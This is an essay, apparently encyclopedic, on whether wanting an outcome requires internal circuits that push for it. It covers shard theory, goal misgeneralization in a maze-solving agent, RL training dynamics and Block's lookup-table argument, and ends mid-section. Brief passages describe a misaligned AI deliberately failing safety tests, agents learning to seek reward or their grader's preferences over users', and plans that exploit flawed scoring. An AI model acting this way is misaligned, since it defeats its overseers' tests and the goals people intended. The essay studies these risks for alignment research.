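# Does wanting an outcome require internal circuits that push for it?

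## The claim and the terms it uses

In everyday speech, to want something is to be in a state of mind that tends to make one pursue it. People apply the word to each other, to animals and now to AI systems, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much it implies. It may only summarize how an agent behaves, or it may also describe what is inside the agent. On the second, stronger reading, an agent that wants an outcome must contain a representation of that outcome and circuits that use the representation to favour some actions over others. Shard theory, an account of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, relies on the stronger reading. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that develop from rewarding events and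 become active in particular contexts.

A simple example is a program that moves a mouse through a maze on a screen to a piece of cheese. The layout changes from one maze to the next, and the mouse reaches the cheese each time. "It goes to the cheese" is a description of what has happened so far. Someone who says "it wants the cheese" also predicts that the mouse will find another way round if a wall blocks the usual corridor, and will head for the new spot if the cheese moves. On this view, the mouse turns right at a junction because right leads to the cheese, and would turn left if left did. Such behaviour is goal-directed, which means that the agent chooses it for the outcome it expects, and that the behaviour changes when the expectation or the value of the outcome changes.

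Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly describe goals as representations that steer behaviour rationally and combine with whatever else the agent knows. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that it helps. A habit, by contrast, may continue after it has stopped making sense. Abel and Ho also separate goals from desires, because a desire may never affect behaviour, so the mouse's "wanting" is closer to what they call a goal.

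The predictions about blocked corridors and moved cheese still concern only behaviour, though more of it. Goal-directedness can also be defined without looking inside the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) does this by comparing how probable an agent's path is under two explanations. In the first, the agent is optimising some reward, and the probability is averaged over the rewards it might be optimising. In the second, the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule, and the probability is averaged over possible rules. The agent counts as goal-directed if its paths are more probable on average under the first explanation. The comparison doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at its moves. That matters a great deal on the stronger reading of "want", and explaining why requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

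### Inside the mouse

The mouse moves according to a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities of actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. In their grid world, the situation is a square on the grid and the actions are up, down, left and right. $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that distinguish this policy from others.

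The mouse's policy is a neural network, which is a calculation arranged in layers. A picture of the maze goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple step such as turning negative numbers into zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters and stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with every picture. The maze network in Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, has 3.5 million parameters, and one layer about halfway through it produces 32,768 activations.

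Training sets the network's weights automatically. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, and the training algorithm receives a reward signal when the agent does what the designers wanted (here, reaching the cheese). The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. This doesn't settle whether anything in the trained network represents the reward or the cheese.

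At the end of the calculation the network gives each action a score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, by raising the number $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose the logits are 2 for up, 1 for right and 0 for both down and left. The mouse then goes up with a probability of about 61% and right with about 22%. Now suppose that something in the network adds 2 to the logit for right. Right climbs to 68%, and up falls to 25%, even though its own score has not changed. The probabilities have to share a fixed total, so support for one action always costs the others something. (Language models end in the same way, except that their logits score possible next fragments of text.)

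A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define it as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In a network that classifies images, a feature might be a curve at a certain angle, with a unit that responds to it. The earlier of two connected units excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on such mechanisms, defines a circuit more loosely, as any subgraph of the network's computation, and allows whole components, such as layers, to be nodes. By that definition the entire network is also a circuit, so "the agent contains a circuit that favours the cheese" would be true of any agent that reliably reaches the cheese. The claim has content only if the circuit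 is a narrower part that one could identify and whose function one could describe.

Different fields mean different things by "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four things that people look for in a representation. First, an internal state carries information, meaning that it varies with something in the world. Second, the information is useful for what the agent is doing. The texture of a maze's walls is useful to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not to one looking only for food. Third, the information is in a format that later processing can easily read. The signal leaving the retina contains information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further work. Fourth, the system actually uses the information, so the state affects what happens downstream. A state can meet the first three criteria but not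 the fourth, in which case the animal would behave exactly the same without that state.

A claim about wanting needs an internal state that carries information about the cheese and that later computation uses as information about the cheese. Many machine-learning researchers require only that a state carry information, which may be enough for their purposes. That standard is too weak here, because almost any activity in the network would then "represent" the maze. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out a similar pair of requirements from earlier work by Harding: the activations must bear information about some property, and the system must use that information to perform the task in question. The article also notes a drawback of tying representation to a task, which is that we can then say what a system represents only during a particular task, not in general.

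The last term is *world model*, which here means internal information that predicts what will follow from an action. This term also has a weaker usage. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that the network encode the present state of the world. By their definition, a network shown a picture of the maze contains a model of the cheese's position if some simple function of its activations gives the cheese's actual position. They count the model as learned only if an equally simple function could not compute the position directly from the picture. The mouse may not meet this condition, since the cheese has its own colour and may be easy to find in the raw picture.

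Li and colleagues deliberately leave performance out of their definition of a world model. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, yet it would seem odd to say that it had a model of the game. They also leave out the effects of actions, which reinforcement learning usually counts as part of a world model. A mouse relies on a world model in this fuller sense when it picks a corridor by comparing where each one leads, which takes more than knowing where the cheese is.

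### Three parts of the claim

In these terms, the claim about an agent that wants an outcome has three parts:

1. The agent represents the outcome.
2. The representation pushes action towards the outcome.
3. This push competes with other pushes and can suppress them.

A network can represent an outcome without having anything that pushes for it. A mouse that ran away from cheese would still have to represent where the cheese was, and might do so with the same activations as a mouse that ran towards it. So finding activations that track the cheese, and even finding that the network uses them, does not show that anything in the network pushes the mouse towards the cheese. A network could also have a push without the representation. A simple bias towards "up" and "right" would bring the mouse to any cheese in the upper right of an open field, even if nothing in the network represented cheese.

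Competition matters because an agent is usually pushed towards more than one action. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an analysis of the same maze network, describes the mouse's choice at a junction as a contest between the summed push towards the cheese and the summed push towards a corner of the maze. Suppressing a rival here means lowering its chance of becoming the action, by any process. As the softmax example showed, this can happen without any inhibitory connections between the rivals. The claim that wanting requires dedicated machinery for holding other actions down is therefore stronger than the claim that a push only has to be able to win.

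### What "must" can mean

According to the claim, an agent that wants an outcome *must* have all this inside it, and "must" can be read as a much stronger or weaker requirement.

The claim could be about what "wanting" means. If wanting an outcome just means representing it and being pushed towards it, then an agent without the circuits wants nothing, however well it behaves, and no experiment could show otherwise. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to have a disposition to act, while *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a range of theories that require more and more internal structure.

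Alternatively, the meaning of "want" might not settle whether such circuits are required, but it might still be impossible for an agent to do well across enough varied situations without them. A proof could establish this claim of impossibility, and a single counterexample could refute it. Whether it holds depends heavily on how much competence and variety it assumes. A mouse that only encounters one maze can get by on a memorised list of moves. A stored list for each maze would also work for ten mazes, or a thousand, if the mouse had room for the lists and could tell the mazes apart.

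Alternatively, competent agents without the circuits may be possible, but training in practice hardly ever produces them. Such a rule applies to particular kinds of network, training method and task. It can hold despite exceptions, and researchers can test it by examining the insides of trained networks.

The answers can differ, as they do for flight and wings. The meaning of "fly" doesn't require wings, since balloons fly. Flying fast and far in something heavier than air doesn't require them either, since rockets do it without wings. But every animal that has evolved powered flight has wings. Similarly, the claim about wanting could be false as a matter of meaning and still be a good guide to what one will find in a trained network. The answers may also differ between parts of the claim. Perhaps every broadly competent agent has to represent outcomes, for example, while competition between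 pushes is only something that current training tends to produce. Evidence for one reading of the claim is also not automatically evidence for another. A cheese circuit in a trained network shows that training can produce such a circuit, but not whether some other network could do as well without one.

### Why the inside matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Developers choose what to reward during training and then judge the result mostly by its behaviour. But the same behaviour in training can fit several aims, which may lead to different behaviour later. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same reward in training. They call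 this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Even after the cheese has moved, the agent's behaviour fits several explanations. The agent may be aiming for the corner. It may be aiming for the cheese but misrepresenting where the cheese is. Or it may have no destination and just tend to move up and to the right.

Arghal and colleagues raise two further problems with judging by behaviour. An agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. And a system whose aims differ from those its developers intended could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served its own aims. The second problem is more worrying because more testing of the same kind may not expose it. Mini and colleagues also warn that behavioural analysis can mislead, so they looked for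 goals inside the maze network. If aiming for the cheese and aiming for the corner involve different circuits, finding those circuits might let someone tell the two aims apart before anyone moved the cheese.

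## How a learned value is supposed to bid for actions

Pope and Turner proposed shard theory to explain how a brain that starts out with a few simple rewards ends up with values as specific as a fondness for one drink. They define a value as a contextual influence on decisions, which is broader than the everyday meaning. Turner gives the example of wanting pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby, which counts as a value just as honesty does. A shard is the set of learned computations behind such an influence, strengthened by a series of similar rewarding events.

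### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who discovers juice. The baby happens to grab a pouch, and some juice reaches its tongue. Innate circuitry responds to the sugar with a reward signal, and the brain strengthens whatever computations were active just beforehand, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a network's weights. Put into words, the result might be "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it". This is a reflex that depends on what the baby currently sees, so it does nothing when the pouch is behind the baby's back.

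But babies also turn and crawl, and sometimes that leads to juice, so the computations behind turning and crawling grow stronger too. Meanwhile, the baby builds a world model by learning to predict what it will see and hear next. The model comes to include the concept of a juice pouch as an object that stays where it is when out of sight. Because this concept is active in nearly every episode that ends in juice, reward strengthens the connections from the concept to action. A single influence that depends on "juice pouch" can then replace many that each depend on a particular view of a pouch.

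The last step comes when the baby can imagine where a plan leads. Suppose it thinks of crawling to the kitchen, and its world model predicts a pouch there. The juice-shard activates and raises the chance that the baby carries out the plan. Pope and Turner call this bidding. The shard fires in ways that would have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, and it may also make plans that end without juice less likely.

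Although shards are said to bid for actions, they do no planning of their own by default, according to Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC and wrote a critical summary of the theory. They influence a planner, and only in ways that have worked before. If calling up a memory of juice has tended to produce plans that end in juice, reward will have shaped the baby's juice-shard to call up that memory at the right moments. But there is no particular reason to expect the shard to draw the planner's attention to a juice pouch in the room if nothing has done so before.

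The learned value bids for actions that lead to juice, not reward. A baby has a concept of juice pouches but presumably none of its own reward circuitry, so the reward signal had no computation about reward to strengthen. Turner argues that, for the same reason, the reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues. The mouse going to the corner is consistent with this, since reward could have strengthened computations about the corner as easily as computations about the cheese.

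The theory is incomplete as an account of human psychology. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares it with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a situation or an act with what follows. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value-learning in the brain less local than the theory implies. For example, a child who hears that the juice has gone off may refuse it in every room of the house, without having had a bad experience with it in any of them.

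### The bid as a formula

Pope and Turner give their account in words. The following formula is a reconstruction of it, for an agent in context $c$ that is considering an action $a$:

$$S(a, c) = \sum_i \alpha_i(c)\, u_i\big(\hat{o}(a, c)\big)$$

Here $\hat{o}(a, c)$ is the outcome the world model predicts if the agent takes action $a$ in context $c$. The term $u_i$ is shard $i$'s support for that outcome, which is negative if the shard counts against it, and $\alpha_i(c)$ is how active the shard is in that context. The product of the two is the shard's bid. The sum of the bids is the action's score, and softmax can turn the scores of the possible actions into probabilities, just as it does with logits.

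Suppose the baby has a juice-shard and also a company-shard, which favours being near a parent. It can crawl to the kitchen, where it expects juice but no parent, or stay in the living room, where it expects a parent but no juice. Suppose the juice-shard's support is 3 for the kitchen and −1 for the living room, and the company-shard's is −2 for the kitchen and 2 for the living room. When the baby is thirsty, the juice-shard's activation is 0.9 and the company-shard's is 0.5. The kitchen then scores 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.7 and the living room scores 0.1, so the baby has an 83% probability of going to the kitchen. After a full bottle, the juice-shard's activation drops to 0.1 and the probability falls to 17%, although neither shard's support has changed.

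If the baby is still thirsty but learns that someone has moved the juice to the living room, activations and support stay the same. Only the predicted outcomes change, and the baby almost always stays where it is. An observer who saw only this behavior could not tell whether the baby knew the juice had moved or had a full stomach.

The formula simplifies the theory. It adds up the bids, though they might combine in other ways. It also takes the list of options as given, whereas on Chan's description much of a shard's influence may come from affecting which plans the agent thinks of.

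### Cues and predicted outcomes

Turner later told a speculative story about training an AI to value diamonds, a goal that avoids the complexity of human values. The AI controls a robot and has already learned a lot about the world from images, text and human demonstrations. The trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. They also swap the diamonds for other objects and penalize it for approaching those, so that "go to shiny things" earns less reward than "go to diamonds". The training first forms an influence on the AI's actions that Turner roughly translates as "if diamond nearby, then approach". This influence is stronger the more strongly the network represents a diamond nearby.

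Unlike the formula, this kind of bid leaves out the predicted outcome. It has the form $\alpha_i(c)\, w_i(a)$, where the support $w_i$ attaches directly to the action. Suppose a pane of glass stands between the robot and the diamond, and the way around it at first leads away from the diamond. A robot that bids only on present cues goes up to the glass and stays there, but one that bids on predicted outcomes goes around, because its world model predicts that pushing against the glass won't get it to the diamond.

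Later in the story, the tasks become mazes and chess games, each with a diamond at the end, so the AI has to act well long before it gets near one. Reward now strengthens computations that work out which actions lead to diamonds. Turner expects the diamond-shard to eventually bid more strongly for actions that lead to more diamonds.

Turner calls even the early robot "motivated by diamonds" because its behaviour depends on a real concept of diamond. This meets part of the claim about wanting, because the network represents diamonds and that representation pushes it to act. But it represents a diamond that is present rather than the state of having reached one, and the push would persist even if the network had information that approaching was useless. If goal-directed behaviour has to change with the expected outcome, then only bids based on predicted outcomes count as wanting in the strong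 sense, and the early robot has something more like an attraction to diamonds.

The line between reacting to cues and predicting outcomes is not sharp. In a wide range of rooms, a network with enough cues ("diamond behind glass, so go left") would look like one that predicts outcomes, and a real network could contain both. Even the finished AI in Turner's story has a mixed diamond-shard. One part favours acquiring diamonds and is active in most situations, while another favours seeing them and is active only when they are close by. So the AI may go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere, although it could have taken the hundred and then come back to look.

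### Values that steer the search for plans

Turner thinks that values do not work by listing every possible plan, scoring them all, and carrying out the winner, although the formula can be read that way. Any scoring rule that an agent learns from experience will contain errors, and a thorough search for the highest score will tend to find them. For example, some conceivable plan may yield a heap of convincing fake diamonds and score higher than every plan that yields real ones.

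Turner uses the analogy of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, while the first has none, even if his idea of hard work is a little off.

In the same way, the diamond-shard is supposed to shape the AI's search for plans from within. It brings some plans to mind and makes the AI develop the promising ones and drop others. If the AI considers looking for plans that would trick its own sense of what leads to diamonds, its world model predicts that doing so would produce few diamonds, and the shard bids against it. The AI isn't looking for a high score. On this reading, the formula describes how an agent chooses among the few plans it actually thinks of.

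How much protection this gives depends on the world model, because a shard can only bid against a trick that the world model represents as a trick. An agent that compares many plans will also sometimes choose a plan because it overestimated that plan's value, even if it never looked for overestimates. This happens more often as the agent compares more plans, so the difference between steering a search and being its target shrinks. If Turner's picture is right, people who examine networks may find no single place where the agent's objective sits, only influences at many stages of its thinking.

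### Byrnes's thought assessors

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with future AI in mind, assigns the roles differently. In his model, a learned part of the brain called the thought generator produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the kitchen and have some juice". Learned thought assessors then each predict a signal or reaction from innate circuitry deeper in the brain, for instance that something sweet is on its way. The innate circuitry combines these predictions with what it senses directly and evaluates the thought overall. If the evaluation is good, the thought stays and leads to action; otherwise, another thought replaces it.

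Byrnes used disgust as an example in a reply to Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC). In Byrnes's account, part of disgust is innate, part is a concept in the world model, and part is something like a trained output attached to the world model. That output feeds into a hardwired brainstem system that also receives tastes and smells, so a person can feel disgust at a first bite without having learned to. Chan had contrasted Byrnes's theory, in which complex drives are innate, with Pope and Turner's, in which almost everything is learned. Byrnes thought this contrast was confused. He more or less agrees that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli can be innate.

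The remaining disagreement is about where the push comes from. In shard theory, juice has its own learned machinery, which acts on the planner and competes with other shards over the same plan. In Byrnes's model, the same assessors grade every thought, and only the learned link between the concept and the assessors is specific to juice. Thoughts come up one after another, and each is kept or discarded according to its grade. If the assessors simply added up contributions from the concepts in a thought, the result would be close to the bidding formula. But someone looking for a juice circuit would find little more than some weights leading into shared machinery. The representation of juice would still push action, so the claim about wanting would survive, though without circuits devoted to one outcome.

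### Whether training produces the intended concept

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to align, doubts that the training in the diamond story would produce a diamond-shard. Soares argues that training that stays focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. Tasks that demand real thinking would produce intelligence, but their rewards would also promote goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any diamond-like goals that did form would be for a mix of things, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a particular style, and being close to a diamond rather than there being one.

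Turner answered that the training plan already includes the hard tasks and that each ends at a diamond. Diamonds appear in every rewarded episode, while chess appears in only some. Turner agreed that the diamond-shard might not form properly and called this a primary way the story could go wrong, but expected fairly simple changes to the training to solve it. Turner also asked why the other goals should form *instead of* a diamond goal rather than alongside it. A strong diamond-shard would bid against any plan, including one for self-modification, that the AI expected to fill the world with something other than diamonds.

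That last argument assumes the diamond-shard exists, so it can't show whether training would produce one. The mouse that ignored the cheese shows that the failure Soares describes does happen, although the mouse's training included nothing like Turner's swapped objects. Systematic mistakes by the trainers would be harder to deal with. One commenter on the diamond story pointed out that if the trainers' errors follow a simple pattern, the AI can learn the pattern. If they always mistake a certain kind of glass for diamond, then pursuing "diamond or that glass" earns more reward than pursuing "diamond", even for an AI with a good concept of diamond. Turner's story allows for occasional mistaken rewards, which would only weakly strengthen the wrong computations, but not for consistent ones.

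### How much the theory predicts

Chan questions how much shard theory predicts beyond the fact that policies have parts, and the formula makes this a serious worry. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same context can be given one shard per context, active only there, which favours the outcome of whatever the policy does. As long as different actions lead to different outcomes, the formula then reproduces the policy's choices, so even a lookup table counts as having shards. Turner responds to this kind of complaint that one can't just say "a shard made me do it" about any behaviour. Shards come from particular rewarding events and are active in particular contexts, so a strong pull towards something unconnected to an agent's rewarded experience would count against the theory. The theory's content therefore lies in its claims about training history, how many shards there are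 and how broadly each one applies, and it has offered few numbers for these.

Others object that the theory is old. One reviewer thought that most of its claims were at least roughly true but that almost none of the true ones were original. The reviewer said they had already appeared in models of the mind as a collection of agents and in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as predicting its own input, and added that the new vocabulary makes this research harder to find. In the discussion under Chan's summary, the writer of an earlier series of essays on "subagents" noted that subagents also send competing bids to a mechanism that picks the winner, partly based on reinforcement learning, and that some subagents act from habit without planning. LawrenceC agreed that the two accounts had a lot in common and regretted not having reviewed the essays.

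Another reader thought the theory closely matched neuroscientists' explanation of how a lamprey chooses between fleeing and mating, and took this as support for it. The match is some support for the idea that options compete in brains, but it isn't evidence either way on whether reward attaches to concepts in a world model, which is the more distinctive part of Pope and Turner's account.

The biggest gap is what happens when shards disagree. By the end of the diamond story, the AI also has shards for power, reward, games and human approval. It notices that its shards sometimes work against each other, as when it misses the hundred diamonds. The shards then strike a bargain, which Turner calls a values handshake, and the AI acts on one consistent set of preferences from then on. Nothing in the story determines the terms of the bargain. One critic complained that the theory's advocates were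 ignoring the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of them. Another expected the shards most closely tied to planning and reflection to take over, leaving the others as urges for the AI to plan around.

Turner has admitted that he got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material, and that he had not yet confirmed some basic suspicions about real systems. Later work on the maze network examined some of them. In a more recent discussion about AI systems that reason in writing before they act, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant judged the theory incomplete rather than wrong, but thought that people's uses of it so far had probably caused more mistakes than progress.

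### What varied training favours

Chan also predicted, contrary to the theory, that training on enough different tasks would replace a collection of shards with a single aim, which Pope and Turner consider untypical. In narrow training, many things correlate with reward, as the cheese and the corner did. Fewer would do so across a wider range of tasks, so an agent that pursued an imperfect stand-in for reward would do worse than one that represented reward and pursued it directly.

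Byrnes objected that programmers who don't want this will design the training to avoid it. Turner objected that reward can only strengthen what an agent actually does. Suppose that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, could have earned a million points through a glitch that required 300 precise actions in a row. It would almost never have performed that sequence by chance, so training would not have selected for using the glitch. Turner estimated about a 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding *mainly* on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they give it at least some weight.

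Researchers have since begun to put these arguments into equations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers GRPO, a training method in which a language model makes a group of attempts at a task and each attempt earns credit according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group's. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the attempts and its average credit is $\bar{A}$, then each round of training raises its log-weight, which governs how often it appears, by

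$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. With the constant set to 1, a behaviour that appears in half of the attempts with an average credit of 0.2 gains 0.1 per round. One that is ten times as good but appears in one attempt in a thousand gains only 0.002. This is Turner's point about the glitch in quantitative form. Taking a behaviour's initial frequency together with its advantage under the reward, the report's authors could predict its course through training more accurately. Frequency alone was informative, but it could change dramatically along the way.

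However, a strategy that starts out rare can catch up if it works in every kind of task, because it gains a little in each one, while a trick that works in one kind of task gains only there. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability means the diversity must be multiplied by roughly the same factor for it to dominate.

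Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general treatment. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The framework treats a trait as something a model does at a certain rate, so it doesn't identify which circuits produce the trait, but it does give a reason to expect broad influences to crowd out narrow ones. The influence that prevails need not be reward-seeking. Every task in Turner's curriculum ends at a diamond, so seeking diamonds also works in all of them, but nothing in those tasks would favour it over seeking reward.

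Experiments on real models have so far given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in which they took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

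## The argument that wanting requires such circuits, and the counterexamples

Shard theory explains how circuits that push for outcomes might form in a brain or a network. It is a further claim that anything which wants an outcome must contain such circuits. The argument for this claim starts from behaviour and works inwards:

1. The agent's actions vary with the location of the outcome. The mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left, and right when it is on the right.
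2. So something inside the agent carries information about that location.
3. So the agent uses this information to choose its actions.
4. So the agent contains a circuit that pushes it towards the outcome.

Only the step from varied actions to internal information has a proof, though every step sounds plausible. Most of the disagreement is about the final step, which concludes that there must be a circuit.

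### How much information has to be inside

In information theory, the mutual information of two things measures how much one reveals about the other. Let $G$ be the location of the cheese (the goal) and $A$ the mouse's action. Then

$$I(G;A) = \sum_{g,a} p(g,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(g,a)}{p(g)\,p(a)}$$

The fraction compares how often a location and an action occur together with how often they would by chance. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so $I(G;A)$ is also 0. $I(G;A)$ is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

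Now let $H$ be the internal state through which all of the cheese's influence on the action passes. Someone who already knows $H$ can't predict the action any better by also learning where the cheese is, so $I(G;A \mid H) = 0$, where the bar means "given". What $H$ and $A$ together reveal about $G$ is the same whichever of them one looks at first:

$$I(G;H) + I(G;A \mid H) = I(G;A) + I(G;H \mid A)$$

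The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative, because mutual information never is. It follows that

$$I(G;A) \le I(G;H)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. The mouse's action can't reveal more about the cheese than its internal state does.

Suppose the mouse stands where four corridors meet, and the cheese is equally likely to be at the end of any of them. Specifying its location takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A mouse that always takes the correct corridor has $I(G;A) = 2$ bits, so its internal state must carry 2 bits about the cheese. If the mouse is correct only 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other corridors, its internal state must carry at least $I(G;A) \approx 0.64$ bits. A state that only encodes which pair of corridors the cheese is in carries 1 bit, so a mouse that relies on it can't be correct every time.

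The inequality is easy to satisfy, however, because the picture of the maze already contains the cheese's location, so the first layer of the network will usually have the required 2 bits. If the layers form a single chain, the same bound applies to every layer, including the last. But the proof doesn't specify how the information is encoded. The 2 bits could be in a single activation or spread across thousands, in a format that no simple function could extract. The bound is also the same for a mouse that avoids the cheese by always running into the opposite corridor.

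The inequality constrains $H$ only if the cheese moves. If the cheese is always in the same place, $G$ has only one possible value, $I(G;A)$ is zero, and a fixed habit of going there is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with the cheese always in the same place, so it could succeed in training without any information about where the cheese was.

A mouse can also find cheese that does move without any advance information about it. Imagine that it keeps its left paw on the wall, goes down each corridor in turn, and stops when it bites into something. Where it ends up shares 2 bits with the cheese's location, but its first move shares none. The inequality still holds for the run as a whole, because the information arrives through the mouse's mouth: two corridors without a bite and then a bite means the third corridor. Until the mouse has bitten the cheese or ruled out three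 corridors, no state inside it pins down where the cheese is. A test that allowed only one try would expose the difference, since this mouse would then succeed a quarter of the time. (Theorems that derive a world model from an agent's competence assume much more than the bound does, such as success at many different goals.)

We need a causal test to show that a system uses the information it carries. Suppose a lamp always shines over the corridor with the cheese, and the mouse has learned to go to the lamp. Its actions share 2 bits of information with the cheese's location, but if someone moved the cheese and left the lamp alone, the mouse would run into an empty corridor. If moving only the cheese changes what the mouse does, something $H$ carries about the cheese affects the choice. Even then, the effect might not come from anything we would call a push.

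### A table in place of a push

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that holds intelligent typed conversations of up to an hour by looking up every reply. Only finitely many strings of sentences fit into that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out how one particular person would answer. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types that string's next sentence. It can answer sensibly whatever anyone types, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He thinks the method would also work for a robot with eyes and arms. An intelligent being could have senses of limited resolution, and then only finitely many sequences of sensations would be possible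 in a given time.

Block's example is about intelligence, but it also applies to wanting. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants tea. In the strings where someone offers her coffee, she politely asks for tea, and in those where the kettle is broken, she suggests borrowing one from the neighbours. The machine's replies vary with how she could get tea. The set of strings that match the conversation so far carries that information, and the machine uses it to pick the next sentence. The argument's premises hold for this machine, but the conclusion does not. The machine has a separate entry for each conversation, and nothing in it pushes towards tea across conversations. Deleting the reply about the broken kettle would leave the others unchanged, and no single part of the machine could be turned up to make it keener on tea. Calling the whole table a tea circuit would make the claim empty, as with the whole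 maze network.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block assumes roughly $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives $10^{1500}$ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. By the same reasoning, the table shows that the meaning of "acts as if it wants tea" doesn't include a reusable push, and that a system with unlimited memory could behave this way without one. The table has less bearing on agents that could exist. A grid of 10 by 10 squares, each either wall or floor, has $2^{100}$ layouts, or about $10^{30}$. A maze network with 3.5 million parameters can't hold an entry for each, so if it does well on most of them, it must reuse computations across layouts.

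Reuse alone doesn't amount to a push towards the cheese. A mouse can find the cheese in every maze without loops by reusing one small rule, which is to keep its left paw on the wall. Limiting time and memory makes a reusable push more likely, but as Block points out in reply to a similar move, restricting a system's resources puts a condition on its insides. The claim would then no longer follow from behaviour. The right condition is also hard to specify. If a system must avoid exponential growth in its resources altogether, people may not qualify, since human brains might only postpone that growth for long enough to get by.

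Some existing systems lack the relevant push. In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but no part of Jones favours strong moves over weak ones. That selection happens inside the grandmasters, so anyone searching for chess-playing circuits has to look beyond Jones.

Block also imagines a computer that predicts someone's behaviour by computing the path of every particle in their body. He doubts that it would be intelligent. But it would not be a counterexample to the claim about circuits, because the simulated brain would have the same circuits as the original, and editing them would change the computer's behaviour. Block allows that Martians with very different minds could be just as intelligent as humans, and rules out only some kinds of processing, such as the table's. Someone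 can likewise deny that the table wants tea without holding that wanting requires shards.

A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine isn't a perfect imitation of an intelligent speaker. For example, it couldn't discuss events that happened after its programmers finished. Block answers that an intelligent person can be out of touch too, and that the programmers could keep updating the machine's stored strings. Defending a purely behavioural account would require a flaw that more strings couldn't fix, which is hard to find for conversations of limited length.

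### The queen that comes out early

Philosophers had already argued about whether an agent's wants and beliefs must be explicitly represented inside it. Jerry Fodor held that they must. According to his language of thought hypothesis, thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols physically present in the brain. On this view, wanting tea is having a symbol in the brain that means "I have tea" and plays the role of a desire. Philosophers sometimes picture such symbols as being in a "desire box".

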